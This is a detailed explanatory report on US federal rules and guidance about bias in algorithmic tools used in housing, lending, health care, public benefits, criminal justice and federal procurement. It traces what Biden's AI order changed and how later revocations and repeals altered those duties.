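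HUD warned that both advertisers and platforms could violate the Fair Housing Act. It told advertisers to label housing advertisements correctly, check the audience lists they upload and monitor who sees the advertisements "to the extent possible". It said platforms should run housing advertisements through a separate process, remove targeting options that stand in for protected traits, and look for less discriminatory algorithms. They should also test the whole system, for example by running advertisements for two equivalent homes at the same time and comparing the audiences.

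HUD probably asked more of developers in its advertising guidance than agencies did in any other guidance. A large platform typically builds and runs its own delivery algorithm, so it cannot blame a separate vendor, and advertisers can see little of how the algorithm works. The advice was realistic, because some platforms had already restricted their targeting tools. When HUD suggested switching off the feature that finds similar audiences, it cited Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department. In 2026, HUD told the public not to rely on the guidance any longer.

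### Lenders and home valuations

The order only encouraged the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to act. HUD's guidance on tenant screening cites a January 2024 CFPB advisory opinion on screening companies' duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to have procedures for including the outcome of court cases. These procedures are meant to prevent a report from listing an eviction case without mentioning that the tenant won. Before the order, the bureau had warned companies in 2021 against matching records to people by name alone and had published a study of the market in 2022.

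The main result for lenders was a rule on automated valuation models, which estimate a home's value from data such as nearby sales. The Federal Reserve (2024) and five other regulators, including the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced the rule on 17 July 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025.

The rule, in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), applies to mortgage lenders and to companies that package mortgages for investors. When they use these models for certain decisions about a mortgage on someone's main home, they must have policies and controls designed to meet five standards. Four come from the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law: confidence in the estimates, protection against data manipulation, avoidance of conflicts of interest, and random testing. The regulators used their power under the act to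 add a fifth, compliance with anti-discrimination law.

Some commenters objected that lenders already had to obey those laws. The regulators agreed, but said the fifth standard created an "independent requirement" to have procedures for complying. A lender without such procedures can therefore break the rule even if none of its valuations is discriminatory. Some commenters had asked for guidance on how to measure disparate impact and compare alternative models, but the regulators did not prescribe a test or threshold. Lenders can choose methods that suit their size and risks.

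Several commenters wanted the regulators to put the burden on the models' vendors. They argued that lenders cannot see inside a vendor's proprietary model, and that small credit unions lack the bargaining power to demand access and make too few loans for a meaningful test. A credit union that makes 60 mortgage loans a year, five of them in mostly Black neighbourhoods, could not tell whether its results reflected a biased model or chance.

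The regulators answered that the statute covers lenders and issuers, and that lenders "remain responsible" for the third parties they use. They added that lenders should be able to get help from vendors, as they do with other rules. The legal point is sound, but the expectation of help is optimistic for small lenders because the rule does not require vendors to cooperate. The regulators also said that an independent organisation that tested models for many lenders could be useful.

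The rule covers only part of what section 7.3(b) of the order suggested, because it does not apply to underwriting models. Lenders had been testing many of those models for years because of a different kind of pressure.

### How lenders test their models in practice

Financial regulators can send examiners into a bank to look for discrimination even if no customer has complained. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues studied how this affects lenders by interviewing 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. They analysed about 38 hours of recordings for common themes.

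Every participant at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated team for this work. Details varied, but the process usually had four steps:

1. The team rates the model's risk. Models that approve loans or set interest rates get the closest review.
2. It checks the variables. Some lenders sort them into red (banned), yellow (needs further analysis) and green (clearly related to credit).
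3. For high-risk models, it compares results across groups, often with the same impact ratio that agencies use in hiring. Lenders rarely have data on borrowers' race outside mortgage lending, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.
4. If the disparity is large enough, it looks for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well.

Most lenders did the last step with "drop-one" analysis: they removed one variable, retrained the model and measured the effect. Suppose a model approves Black applicants at 0.76 times the rate for white applicants. If removing the variable "years at current address" raises the ratio to 0.82, and the model still predicts defaults almost as well, the team can recommend the new version.

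Removing a variable works poorly for complex models, because the remaining variables can together supply the same information. A few participants said their firms searched more thoroughly, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance.

Lenders also disagreed about how much performance to give up for a fairer model. Some accepted no loss, which rules out many alternatives. One lawyer's firm often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them. Another institution checked whether a model's predictions widened existing gaps in default rates. That check can show that a model adds no new disparity, but not whether a fairer model exists.

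Fear of disparate treatment claims often made it harder for lenders to reduce bias in their models. Many did not let the people who built a model see data on race, or even the results of the bias tests. One engineer said modellers "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong. Many firms also avoided newer methods that reduce bias by using data on race during training, although the researchers think these methods carry less legal risk than lenders believe.

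Participants said examinations motivated them more than lawsuits did. But the fair lending team usually only advised, and executives could reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Testing therefore sometimes served mainly to produce documents to satisfy examiners.

The study included no one from smaller financial institutions or state regulators, and participants may have described their own work too favourably. The interviews took place before recent changes in federal policy. Still, people in different roles agreed that examinations were important, and several described their own employers' practices in unflattering terms.

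Much of the order's guidance appears to have lacked an effective means of enforcement. HUD and Labor recommended many of the same tests that lenders use, but most landlords and employers do not face routine inspections. Black and colleagues point out that the EEOC relies almost entirely on individual complaints. OFCCP was a partial exception because it could examine a contractor's AI in a compliance review without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer in the study said that a company can increase its legal risk by testing when the law does not require it, which would discourage employers from following voluntary advice.

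Examinations do not reach everyone who builds lending models either, because the fair lending laws do not cover companies that only sell credit scores.

### What the order caused and what was already under way

The order prompted OFCCP's guide and Labor's best practices, since both agencies cited it as their reason for writing them. Its influence on HUD is harder to separate from that of earlier plans. HUD's (2024) press release for its two documents cited the order, but also said that the tenant-screening guidance fulfilled a promise from an earlier White House plan for renters' rights. HUD had also already applied its 2022 guidance on criminal records to screening companies. The order probably set HUD a deadline and pushed it to act on advertising, more than it changed HUD's policy on screening.

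On 4 April 2024, nine agencies issued their best-known joint announcement, which also built on earlier work and was published by the Department of Justice as *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Discrimination Will Be Enforcement Target, Agencies Say* (2024), they promised to "vigorously use our collective authorities" whether a violation involved traditional methods or advanced technology. The statement described how agencies meant to use existing laws and gave companies no new duties.

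Four of the nine agencies had made a similar promise a year earlier, in a statement issued by the heads of the CFPB, the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. EPIC's *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023) dates that statement to 25 April 2023, six months before the order. HUD and the departments of Labor, Education, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security joined in 2024. The order may have helped to bring them in, because it required the Justice Department to convene the government's civil rights offices.

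The order had the least influence on lending. The proposed valuation rule already contained the anti-discrimination standard in June 2023, and regulators adopted it with few changes. Lenders' testing programmes are decades older than the order.

### Duties by role

| Document | Legal force | Deployer | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFCCP's contractor guide | Explains binding rules and adds voluntary advice | Keep records, validate tools that have an adverse impact, answer for tools bought from others | No separate duty under OFCCP's laws, but contracts should require records and access | No task |
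| Labor's best practices | Voluntary | Keep human oversight, offer appeals, audit before and during use | Assess impacts, commission independent audits, publish results | No task separate from vendors |
| HUD on tenant screening | HUD's reading of the Fair Housing Act, plus advice | Landlords: publish a policy and decide independently | Screening companies: test models, explain results, correct errors; may be liable | No task |
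| HUD on advertising | HUD's reading of the Fair Housing Act, plus advice | Advertisers: check uploaded lists and monitor audiences | Platforms: limit targeting and test delivery; may be liable | No task separate from platforms |
| Valuation rule | Binding regulation | Lenders and issuers: adopt controls, including for compliance with anti-discrimination law | No direct duty | No direct duty |
| 2024 joint statement | Statement of enforcement plans | Obey existing law | Obey existing law where it applies | Obey existing law where it applies |

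## What did the order change in health care, public benefits and criminal justice?

Before Biden's order, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had already started work on the two most important federal rules on biased AI in health care, using powers from Congress. One requires hospitals, doctors and insurers to look for discrimination in the tools they use. The other required software developers to disclose how they built and tested predictive tools, but HHS decided in October 2026 to repeal that requirement. The order had a more direct effect on public benefits and criminal justice, where agencies wrote new documents because Biden told them to, though these mostly gave advice.

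### What hospitals and insurers have to do

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS published new regulations under it on 6 May 2024. One of them, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any method that a health organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, calculators, eligibility tools and software in medical devices among HHS's examples. The rule therefore applies to a printed chart for estimating kidney function as well as to a machine learning model.

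The regulation covers organisations including hospitals, other health care providers and insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Receiving Medicare payments is enough to bring a provider under the regulation (DLA Piper, 2024), so few American hospitals fall outside it. A company that only sells software to hospitals has no duties under it unless the company itself receives federal health funding.

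The regulation has three parts:

- Organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, in the wording that CustomsMobile (2024) reproduces.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

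HHS added the last two parts after health organisations complained that they could not easily tell whether a tool was discriminatory. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

HHS later confirmed in a letter to health organisations that the regulation does not prescribe particular steps. When it issued the regulation, HHS said that in deciding what was reasonable it would consider an organisation's size and resources, whether the organisation used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large teaching hospital with its own data scientists would have to do more than a rural clinic. A hospital that used a tool on children when the developer had designed it for adults would have a weaker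 defence.

HHS did not forbid protected traits as inputs, because some have a medical purpose. Age, for example, helps predict stroke risk. HHS said it would be more suspicious of race. For years, a common formula for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. This could make them look healthier than they were and delay their being added to the transplant waiting list.

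The duty to identify tools covers only those with inputs that "measure" a protected trait. It can therefore leave out a model that contains no data on race but disadvantages Black patients through postcodes or past spending. DLA Piper notes that the regulation does not directly address implicit bias, which accounts for much of the bias in medical AI.

Many clinical models use age or sex, which narrows the gap. Once a hospital has identified a tool through one of those inputs, it must reduce the risk of discrimination from "the tool's use", and the wording does not limit this to age or sex discrimination. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk would not cover a model built only on postcodes and past bills, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

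HHS's civil rights office enforces the regulation, mostly by investigating complaints. It can ultimately try to end an organisation's federal funding, but that penalty is so severe that the office has good reason to seek an agreement first. Patients can also sue under section 1557 itself, but they often don't know that software played any part in their care, and the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress in these cases in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022).

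### What software developers had to disclose

The rule for developers, "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability" (HTI-1), comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software under powers from Congress. Certification is voluntary, but a developer that refused to meet ONC's conditions would lose most of its market. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hospitals also need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

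HTI-1 applied its strictest disclosure requirements to predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) reproduces the definition of these tools, which covers technology that derives relationships "from training or example data" and uses them to support decisions. This includes a model that learned from old records which patients are likely to develop sepsis, but not a reminder programmed by a doctor to appear for every patient over 65 without a flu vaccination.

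From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied. ONC called these "source attributes", and others compared them to the nutrition label on food. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI, summarises them. They included:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, the patients it was meant for and its known limits
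- the data it learned from, including whether traits such as race or age were inputs
- how the developer tried to make its results fair
- how well it performed in tests, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of these tools, including the risk of unfair results, and publish a summary of how they did so.

ONC did not set a minimum level of accuracy or fairness, so a developer could disclose a poor result and still have its software certified. For some items, such as tests on data from outside organisations, the developer could state that no information was available. The disclosures were meant to let buyers judge the software for themselves. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* describes how an organisation could use the source attributes to decide whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective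 and safe.

The requirement also applied only to tools that the certified developer supplied as part of its own product. If a hospital bought a risk score from a separate company and connected it to its records system, the developer of that system did not have to find out how the score worked. The separate company had no duty under HTI-1 either, unless it also sold certified software.

| | Section 1557 regulation | HTI-1's rules on predictive tools |
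|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Hospitals, other providers and insurers that receive federal funds | Developers of certified health software |
| Main duty | Make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination | Disclose 31 facts about each tool and manage its risks |
| Minimum level of fairness | No numerical threshold | No numerical threshold |
| Start date | 1 May 2025 for the duties to identify and reduce risk | 1 January 2025 |
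| Position in early December 2026 | In force | In force until 28 December 2026 |

### Example: a score that underestimates patients' needs

Suppose a hospital buys software that predicts how much each patient's care will cost next year. It offers regular nurse visits to everyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000. Two patients both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One is white, and his care cost $12,000 last year. The other is Black, and her care cost only $7,000, because she had trouble getting appointments. The software predicts $12,500 for him and $7,500 for her, so only he gets the nurse visits.

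Both predictions may turn out to be accurate. The mistake is to treat future spending as a measure of medical need.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a widely used commercial score. The score did not use race as an input. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

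Since 1 May 2025, the hospital in the example has had to make reasonable efforts to find out what goes into the score. If the inputs include age or sex, it must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. It could check whether Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill, as the researchers did. If it found a gap, it could ask the developer to predict illness instead of cost, let doctors refer patients whom the score had missed, or stop using the score. The regulation does not require any particular one of these steps, but a hospital that found the gap and did nothing would have trouble showing that it had made a reasonable effort.

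If the score came with certified software, HTI-1 required the developer to disclose what the score predicted, how the training data were chosen, whether race was an input, and what the developer had done about fairness. The most useful disclosure would be that the score predicted cost, because a doctor on the hospital's purchasing committee might see the danger at once. The fairness results could be less helpful, because a developer might test only whether the score predicted costs equally well for both groups. The score in the 2019 study did reasonably well on that measure.

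HTI-1 did not require the developer to correct the score, withdraw it or compensate the woman who missed out on a nurse. If she complained to HHS under section 1557, the hospital would have to answer the complaint. The developer's disclosures would affect her case indirectly, since a hospital that ignored a clear warning would look worse than one that received no information.

### What the order added in health care

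Both rules were well under way when Biden signed the order in October 2023. HHS had proposed the section 1557 regulations almost 15 months earlier, on 4 August 2022, according to the Federal Register. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* dates the HTI-1 proposal to April 2023. HHS completed HTI-1 that December, about six weeks after the order, so it had little time to change the rule.

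HHS nevertheless called the section 1557 provision "one of the key pillars" of its response to the order, in an announcement reproduced in The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. The order may have made the provision a higher priority. It may also have encouraged HHS to add the duties to identify and reduce risk, which were not in the proposal. But HHS said it added these duties in response to public comments, and it could have adopted the whole regulation without the order.

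Section 8(b) of the order produced more modest results. HHS published its strategic plan for AI in health on 10 January 2025. The same day, in its letter about the section 1557 regulation, it explained to health providers that the duty to look for discrimination falls on the "users" of a tool. Trump revoked the order ten days later, but this did not change what hospitals or developers had to do, because neither document had created a new duty.

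### What happened to the two health care rules

The section 1557 provision on decision tools, 92.210, is still in force, although a court has struck down other parts of the 2024 regulations. On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi ruled that HHS had exceeded its powers by extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In a Federal Register notice in June 2026, HHS listed the provisions that the court had struck down to the extent that they covered gender identity. The list does not include 92.210, and HHS wrote that the rest of the regulations "remain in force".

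In December 2025, ONC proposed ending developers' duty to publish source attributes. The change was one of seven revisions to certification criteria in HTI-5, a proposed deregulatory rule that would also remove 34 of the 60 criteria. According to Reed Smith, ONC said that nobody had shown the disclosures to be useful in clinical practice, and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

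The final rule was less sweeping overall. ONC removed 14 criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it kept the full repeal for predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to display source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, or keep their information about either up to date. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

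ONC's case for the repeal has some force. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office found that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, and argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, though it is unclear how much of that would come from dropping the disclosures. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give health providers more choice. In a competitive market, a hospital might prefer developers that explain their tools.

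Most commenters opposed the proposed repeal. Some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind, since the disclosures mattered most to the staff who buy software and check its safety. This is the better argument, because a nurse on shift has no time to study how a developer chose its training data, but a purchasing committee can do so once for the whole hospital.

ONC also argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule already deal with unsafe or discriminatory algorithms. Nonalgorithmic replies that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule is a weak substitute too, because it places the duty on hospitals, which need information from developers to carry it out. When HHS judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it considers what the developer disclosed. A hospital whose developer discloses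 nothing will find it harder to detect bias, and may also have a better excuse for missing it.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for all 31 items when buying a model and again whenever the developer updates it. A national hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital, like the small credit unions that buy home valuation models, probably cannot.

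### Automated decisions about public benefits

HHS and the Department of Agriculture published their documents for state and local benefits administrators on 29 April 2024. HHS covered programmes such as Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, while Agriculture covered food aid. Both departments adapted the risk-management practices that the White House budget office had set for federal agencies a month earlier. States were to tell people when AI affected their benefits, let them appeal to a human, test and audit their systems, and check whether outcomes were equitable.

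The documents themselves did not bind states, and a state would not lose federal money just for ignoring the advice on testing for bias. But some of the advice overlapped with duties states already had. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a hearing before a state ends someone's welfare payments. Medicaid regulations normally require ten days' notice before a state reduces or ends benefits, and households that receive food aid can request a hearing within 90 days of a decision. These duties apply whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision.

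Courts had enforced due process rights against algorithms years before the order. Idaho used a formula to set the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and some of them sued after their budgets fell sharply. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the state had violated their right to due process. The state had built the formula on unreliable data, after discarding most of its historical records, and its notices did not give people enough information to challenge the result.

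The advice on checking for equitable outcomes went further than these procedural rights. Suppose a state's software ends food aid whenever it cannot match a name across two databases, and makes more mistakes with people who have two surnames. It wrongly cuts off 600 of 30,000 white households (2%) and 500 of 10,000 Hispanic households (5%). If one in ten of these households appeals, the state hears 60 appeals from white households and 50 from Hispanic ones. Officials who handle each appeal separately would probably not notice that the error rate is two and a half times as high for Hispanic households. They would have to compare error rates across groups to see it.

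Neither department placed duties on the companies that build benefits software. States could pass the requirements on through contracts, for example by demanding access to the rules behind each decision. This would have been harder for a state that had already signed a long contract.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports figures for Texas from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the share to 84%. The figures suggest that many patients would have missed out on treatment if the software had made the final decision. However, they do not show discrimination, and a request that the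 AI does not approve has not yet been refused.

Trump's revocation of the order removed the instruction to produce the two benefits documents, but did not automatically cancel them, because each department had issued its own. In April 2025, the budget office also replaced the memorandum from which the departments had adapted practices. States can now choose whether to follow the documents, but they must still give notice, offer hearings and comply with civil rights law.

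### The Justice Department's report on criminal justice

The Department of Justice published *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* on 3 December 2024, five weeks after the order's deadline. The report's subjects include facial recognition and other surveillance, forensic analysis, predictive policing, and tools that estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. The department wrote that AI could improve efficiency and accuracy but could also endanger civil rights. It mainly advised agencies to test the tools, keep people responsible for decisions and be open about how they use AI.

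The Justice Department's own risk assessment tool had shown bias. Under the First Step Act of 2018, the department uses this tool, called PATTERN, to estimate how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner's score affects whether they can use credits to leave prison early. Reviews for the department's research institute found that PATTERN overestimated the risk for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. A prisoner in one of these groups could therefore stay in prison longer than a white prisoner who was just as likely to reoffend.

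Courts have allowed judges to use such tools even when only their makers can inspect them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that the maker of a risk score called COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge could consider the score at sentencing but could not treat it as the deciding factor. It also required written warnings to judges about the tool's limits, including concerns that it might rate minority defendants as riskier than they are. The ruling placed these safeguards on the score's users and did not require its maker to disclose the method.

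Predictive policing can focus on places or on people. It can send officers back to neighbourhoods they already watch closely, and it is unclear whether it works. Chicago's police used an algorithm to list people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, studied an early version in 2016 and found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police may have used the list to find suspects instead of offering people help. Chicago later abandoned the list.

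The main danger of facial recognition is a false match. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as many. The best algorithms showed much smaller differences, so an agency's choice of product matters, as does what officers do with a match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a blurred image of the thief. Under a settlement in June 2024, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result.

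The Justice Department's report did not bind any police force or court, unlike the Detroit settlement, which binds the city's police. Trump revoked the order 48 days after the report appeared. The Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, wrote after the change of administration that the report "remains a valuable resource". Police forces and courts can still use its advice, but the department is now under no federal order to develop it further.

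## What rules on bias apply when the federal government uses or buys AI?

Federal agencies must assess, test and monitor AI that has a significant effect on people's rights. In 2024 the White House budget office also required them to check whether such AI works worse for some racial or other groups, but it dropped that requirement in April 2025. Since December 2025, agencies that buy large language models have had to include contract terms against ideological bias in the models' answers.

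The 2024 rules were the most binding thing Biden's AI order produced on discrimination, because agencies had to obey them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued them on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow.

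The main document was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. It covered the independent regulatory agencies that Biden had excluded from the order's requirements, because it was also issued under the AI in Government Act of 2020, which defines "agency" more broadly. That act requires OMB to issue guidance on federal AI, so a later president could rewrite the rules but could not leave agencies without any.

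M-24-10 did not apply to national security systems, and its safeguards did not apply to the intelligence agencies. It also gave the public no new rights. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that it did not protect people from abuses of AI by state agencies, even those that receive federal funds. OMB had only encouraged federal agencies to consider the safeguards when they set conditions for grants.

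### Which uses counted as rights-impacting

Suppose the Department of Agriculture, which lends money to farmers, buys a model that scores loan applications for loan officers to consider. Even though an officer makes the decision, the use was rights-impacting under M-24-10 if the score was "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important government services.

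OMB also listed 14 groups of uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting. They included allocating loans, screening tenants, valuing homes, hiring, detecting benefit fraud and predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. The presumption applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn it for a particular system, but had to make the decision personally and after a written risk assessment. The officer then had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally had to publish a summary.

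M-24-10 did not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A points formula that officials at the department wrote by hand would have fallen outside the memorandum, even if it disadvantaged Black farmers. The health care regulation on decision tools is broader in this respect.

### What agencies had to do under M-24-10

Before using the loan model, the department had to take these steps:

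1. **Assess its impact.** Officials had to document the model's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, with particular attention to underserved communities. If they could not get the data from the vendor, they had to get a sufficient description of it.
2. **Look for protected traits and substitutes.** They had to record whether the data included traits such as race or age, and whether the model could use something else, such as a postcode, in their place.
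3. **Test it in realistic conditions.** If the vendor would not reveal the code, officials could send the model test cases and study the results.
4. **Compare groups.** They had to find out whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups.
5. **Deal with the disparities.** They had to reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable.
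6. **Consult affected communities**, for example through public hearings or user tests.
7. **Get an independent review** from someone in the agency who had not helped to develop the system.

The fourth step concerned errors, which can reveal a problem that approval rates don't show. Suppose the department tests the model on 1,000 farmers who repaid earlier loans, and finds that it would have rejected 80 of 800 white farmers (10%) and 48 of 200 Black farmers (24%). The approval rates are 90% and 76%, a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the model wrongly rejects creditworthy Black farmers at more than twice the rate of creditworthy white farmers. OMB did not specify how large a gap had to be to count as significant, so officials would have had to judge that themselves.

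If the department could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions. Otherwise it had to keep monitoring the model for discrimination and review it at least once a year.

The department also had to tell farmers when the model led to an adverse decision about them, and explain any right to appeal. Where practicable, it had to offer a human review of the decision and a convenient way to opt out of the AI. OMB made exceptions to the opt-out for fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigations. A chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if human decisions would be less fair. OMB's example was human decisions that would have a disparate impact on protected groups.

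### The deadline and the ways around it

Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. There were two exceptions.

An agency that could not feasibly meet the deadline could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. It had to apply before 15 October 2024, explain how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and present a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew an extension.

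A chief AI officer could also waive a requirement for a specific system without OMB's approval. The officer had to determine in writing that compliance would increase risks to rights or safety overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to tell OMB within 30 days, recertify the waiver every year and, where the law allowed, publish a summary.

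The waiver process was the weaker safeguard because the approving official worked for the agency that wanted to use the system. The main check was publication, which was least reliable in policing. The ACLU warned that exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information could undermine the memorandum.

### How M-24-18 passed duties to suppliers

An agency that buys a model often cannot carry out these steps without the vendor's help. M-24-10 only recommended contract terms covering that help. Six months later, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, made many such terms mandatory. Agencies had to identify their existing contracts for rights-impacting AI by 1 November 2024 and make them comply by 1 December, less than ten weeks after the memorandum appeared.

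M-24-18 did not bind any company directly. It told agencies what to put in contracts, and a company accepted the duties by signing one. For rights-impacting AI, the duties could include the following:

- **Performance by group.** Agencies had to consider asking for results for each demographic group, in order to "surface discriminatory outcomes".
- **Bias tests.** Where appropriate, contracts had to require the vendor to hand over the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination, or equivalent evaluations by an outside organisation.
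- **Access for the agency's own tests.** The vendor had to give the agency enough access and time, or provide detailed results from real-world testing. Where practicable, the agency had to keep its test data secret so that the vendor could not tune the model to pass.
- **Help with notices and appeals.** The contract had to secure any information that the agency needed to explain or reconsider a decision.
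- **Incident reports.** As far as practicable, the vendor had to report serious failures within 72 hours, or within another period suited to their severity.

OMB recognised that what a supplier can disclose depends on whether it is a developer or a deployer. For a model built into a larger product, OMB listed details of the model's capabilities and safeguards only "to the extent it is available to the vendor". If the company selling the farm loan tool had built it on another firm's language model, the company might have had few of these details to disclose.

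Agencies had more direct influence over model developers when they bought general-purpose generative AI for use across a department. Those contracts had to require documentation of how the developer had trained and tested the model. OMB encouraged, but did not require, agencies to make the tests cover bias.

The Labor Department's guide for federal contractors had recommended similar contract terms, but only as good practice. M-24-18 is therefore the closest the Biden administration came to giving vendors enforceable duties about algorithmic discrimination. But only the agency could enforce them. A rejected farmer was not a party to the contract and normally could not sue the vendor for breaking it.

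### What agencies reported, and what the figures mean

M-24-10 required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and to mark those that affected rights or safety. The combined inventory for 2024 lists more than 2,100 uses. Agencies marked about 350 of them as affecting rights or safety.

The Department of Homeland Security reported 39 such uses in December 2024, of which 29 were in operation. It said that 24 of the 29 met the minimum practices and that the other five had extensions.

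The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies it examined in 2025 rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. But in December 2023, GAO had found that 15 of the 20 agencies whose inventories it checked had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Some of the growth may therefore reflect better reporting.

These figures are weak evidence of how much discrimination took place. In an inventory, a small pilot and a system that checks millions of travellers each count as one use. Agencies also classified their own systems. An extension means that an agency had not yet completed a required practice, which could be a training course or a bias test. Compliance does not prove that a system is fair either, because an agency could follow every step and still judge a remaining disparity acceptable.

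Evidence of discrimination would have to come from error rates or outcomes for each group. OMB told agencies to describe the risk of "inequitable outcomes" in their inventories, but did not expressly require them to publish such rates. The inventories still help people learn which models an agency uses, which they need to know before they can ask for test results.

M-24-10 also had little time to work. It remained in force for only four months after the December deadline.

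### What the 2025 memoranda kept and what they removed

On 3 April 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order, OMB replaced both memoranda. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, contains the new rules on using AI. The White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

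| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI, which combines the two |
| When the presumption applies to a listed use | AI would control or significantly influence the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Impact assessment | Required, with attention to underserved communities | Required, covering civil rights and any expected unlawful discrimination |
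| Data about protected groups | Document it and check for substitutes | Describe it |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Comparing performance across groups | Required | No specific requirement |
| Problems to reduce | Unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and loss of equity | Adverse impacts, including possible violations of civil rights law |
| Telling people about an adverse decision | Required, with exceptions | No separate requirement |
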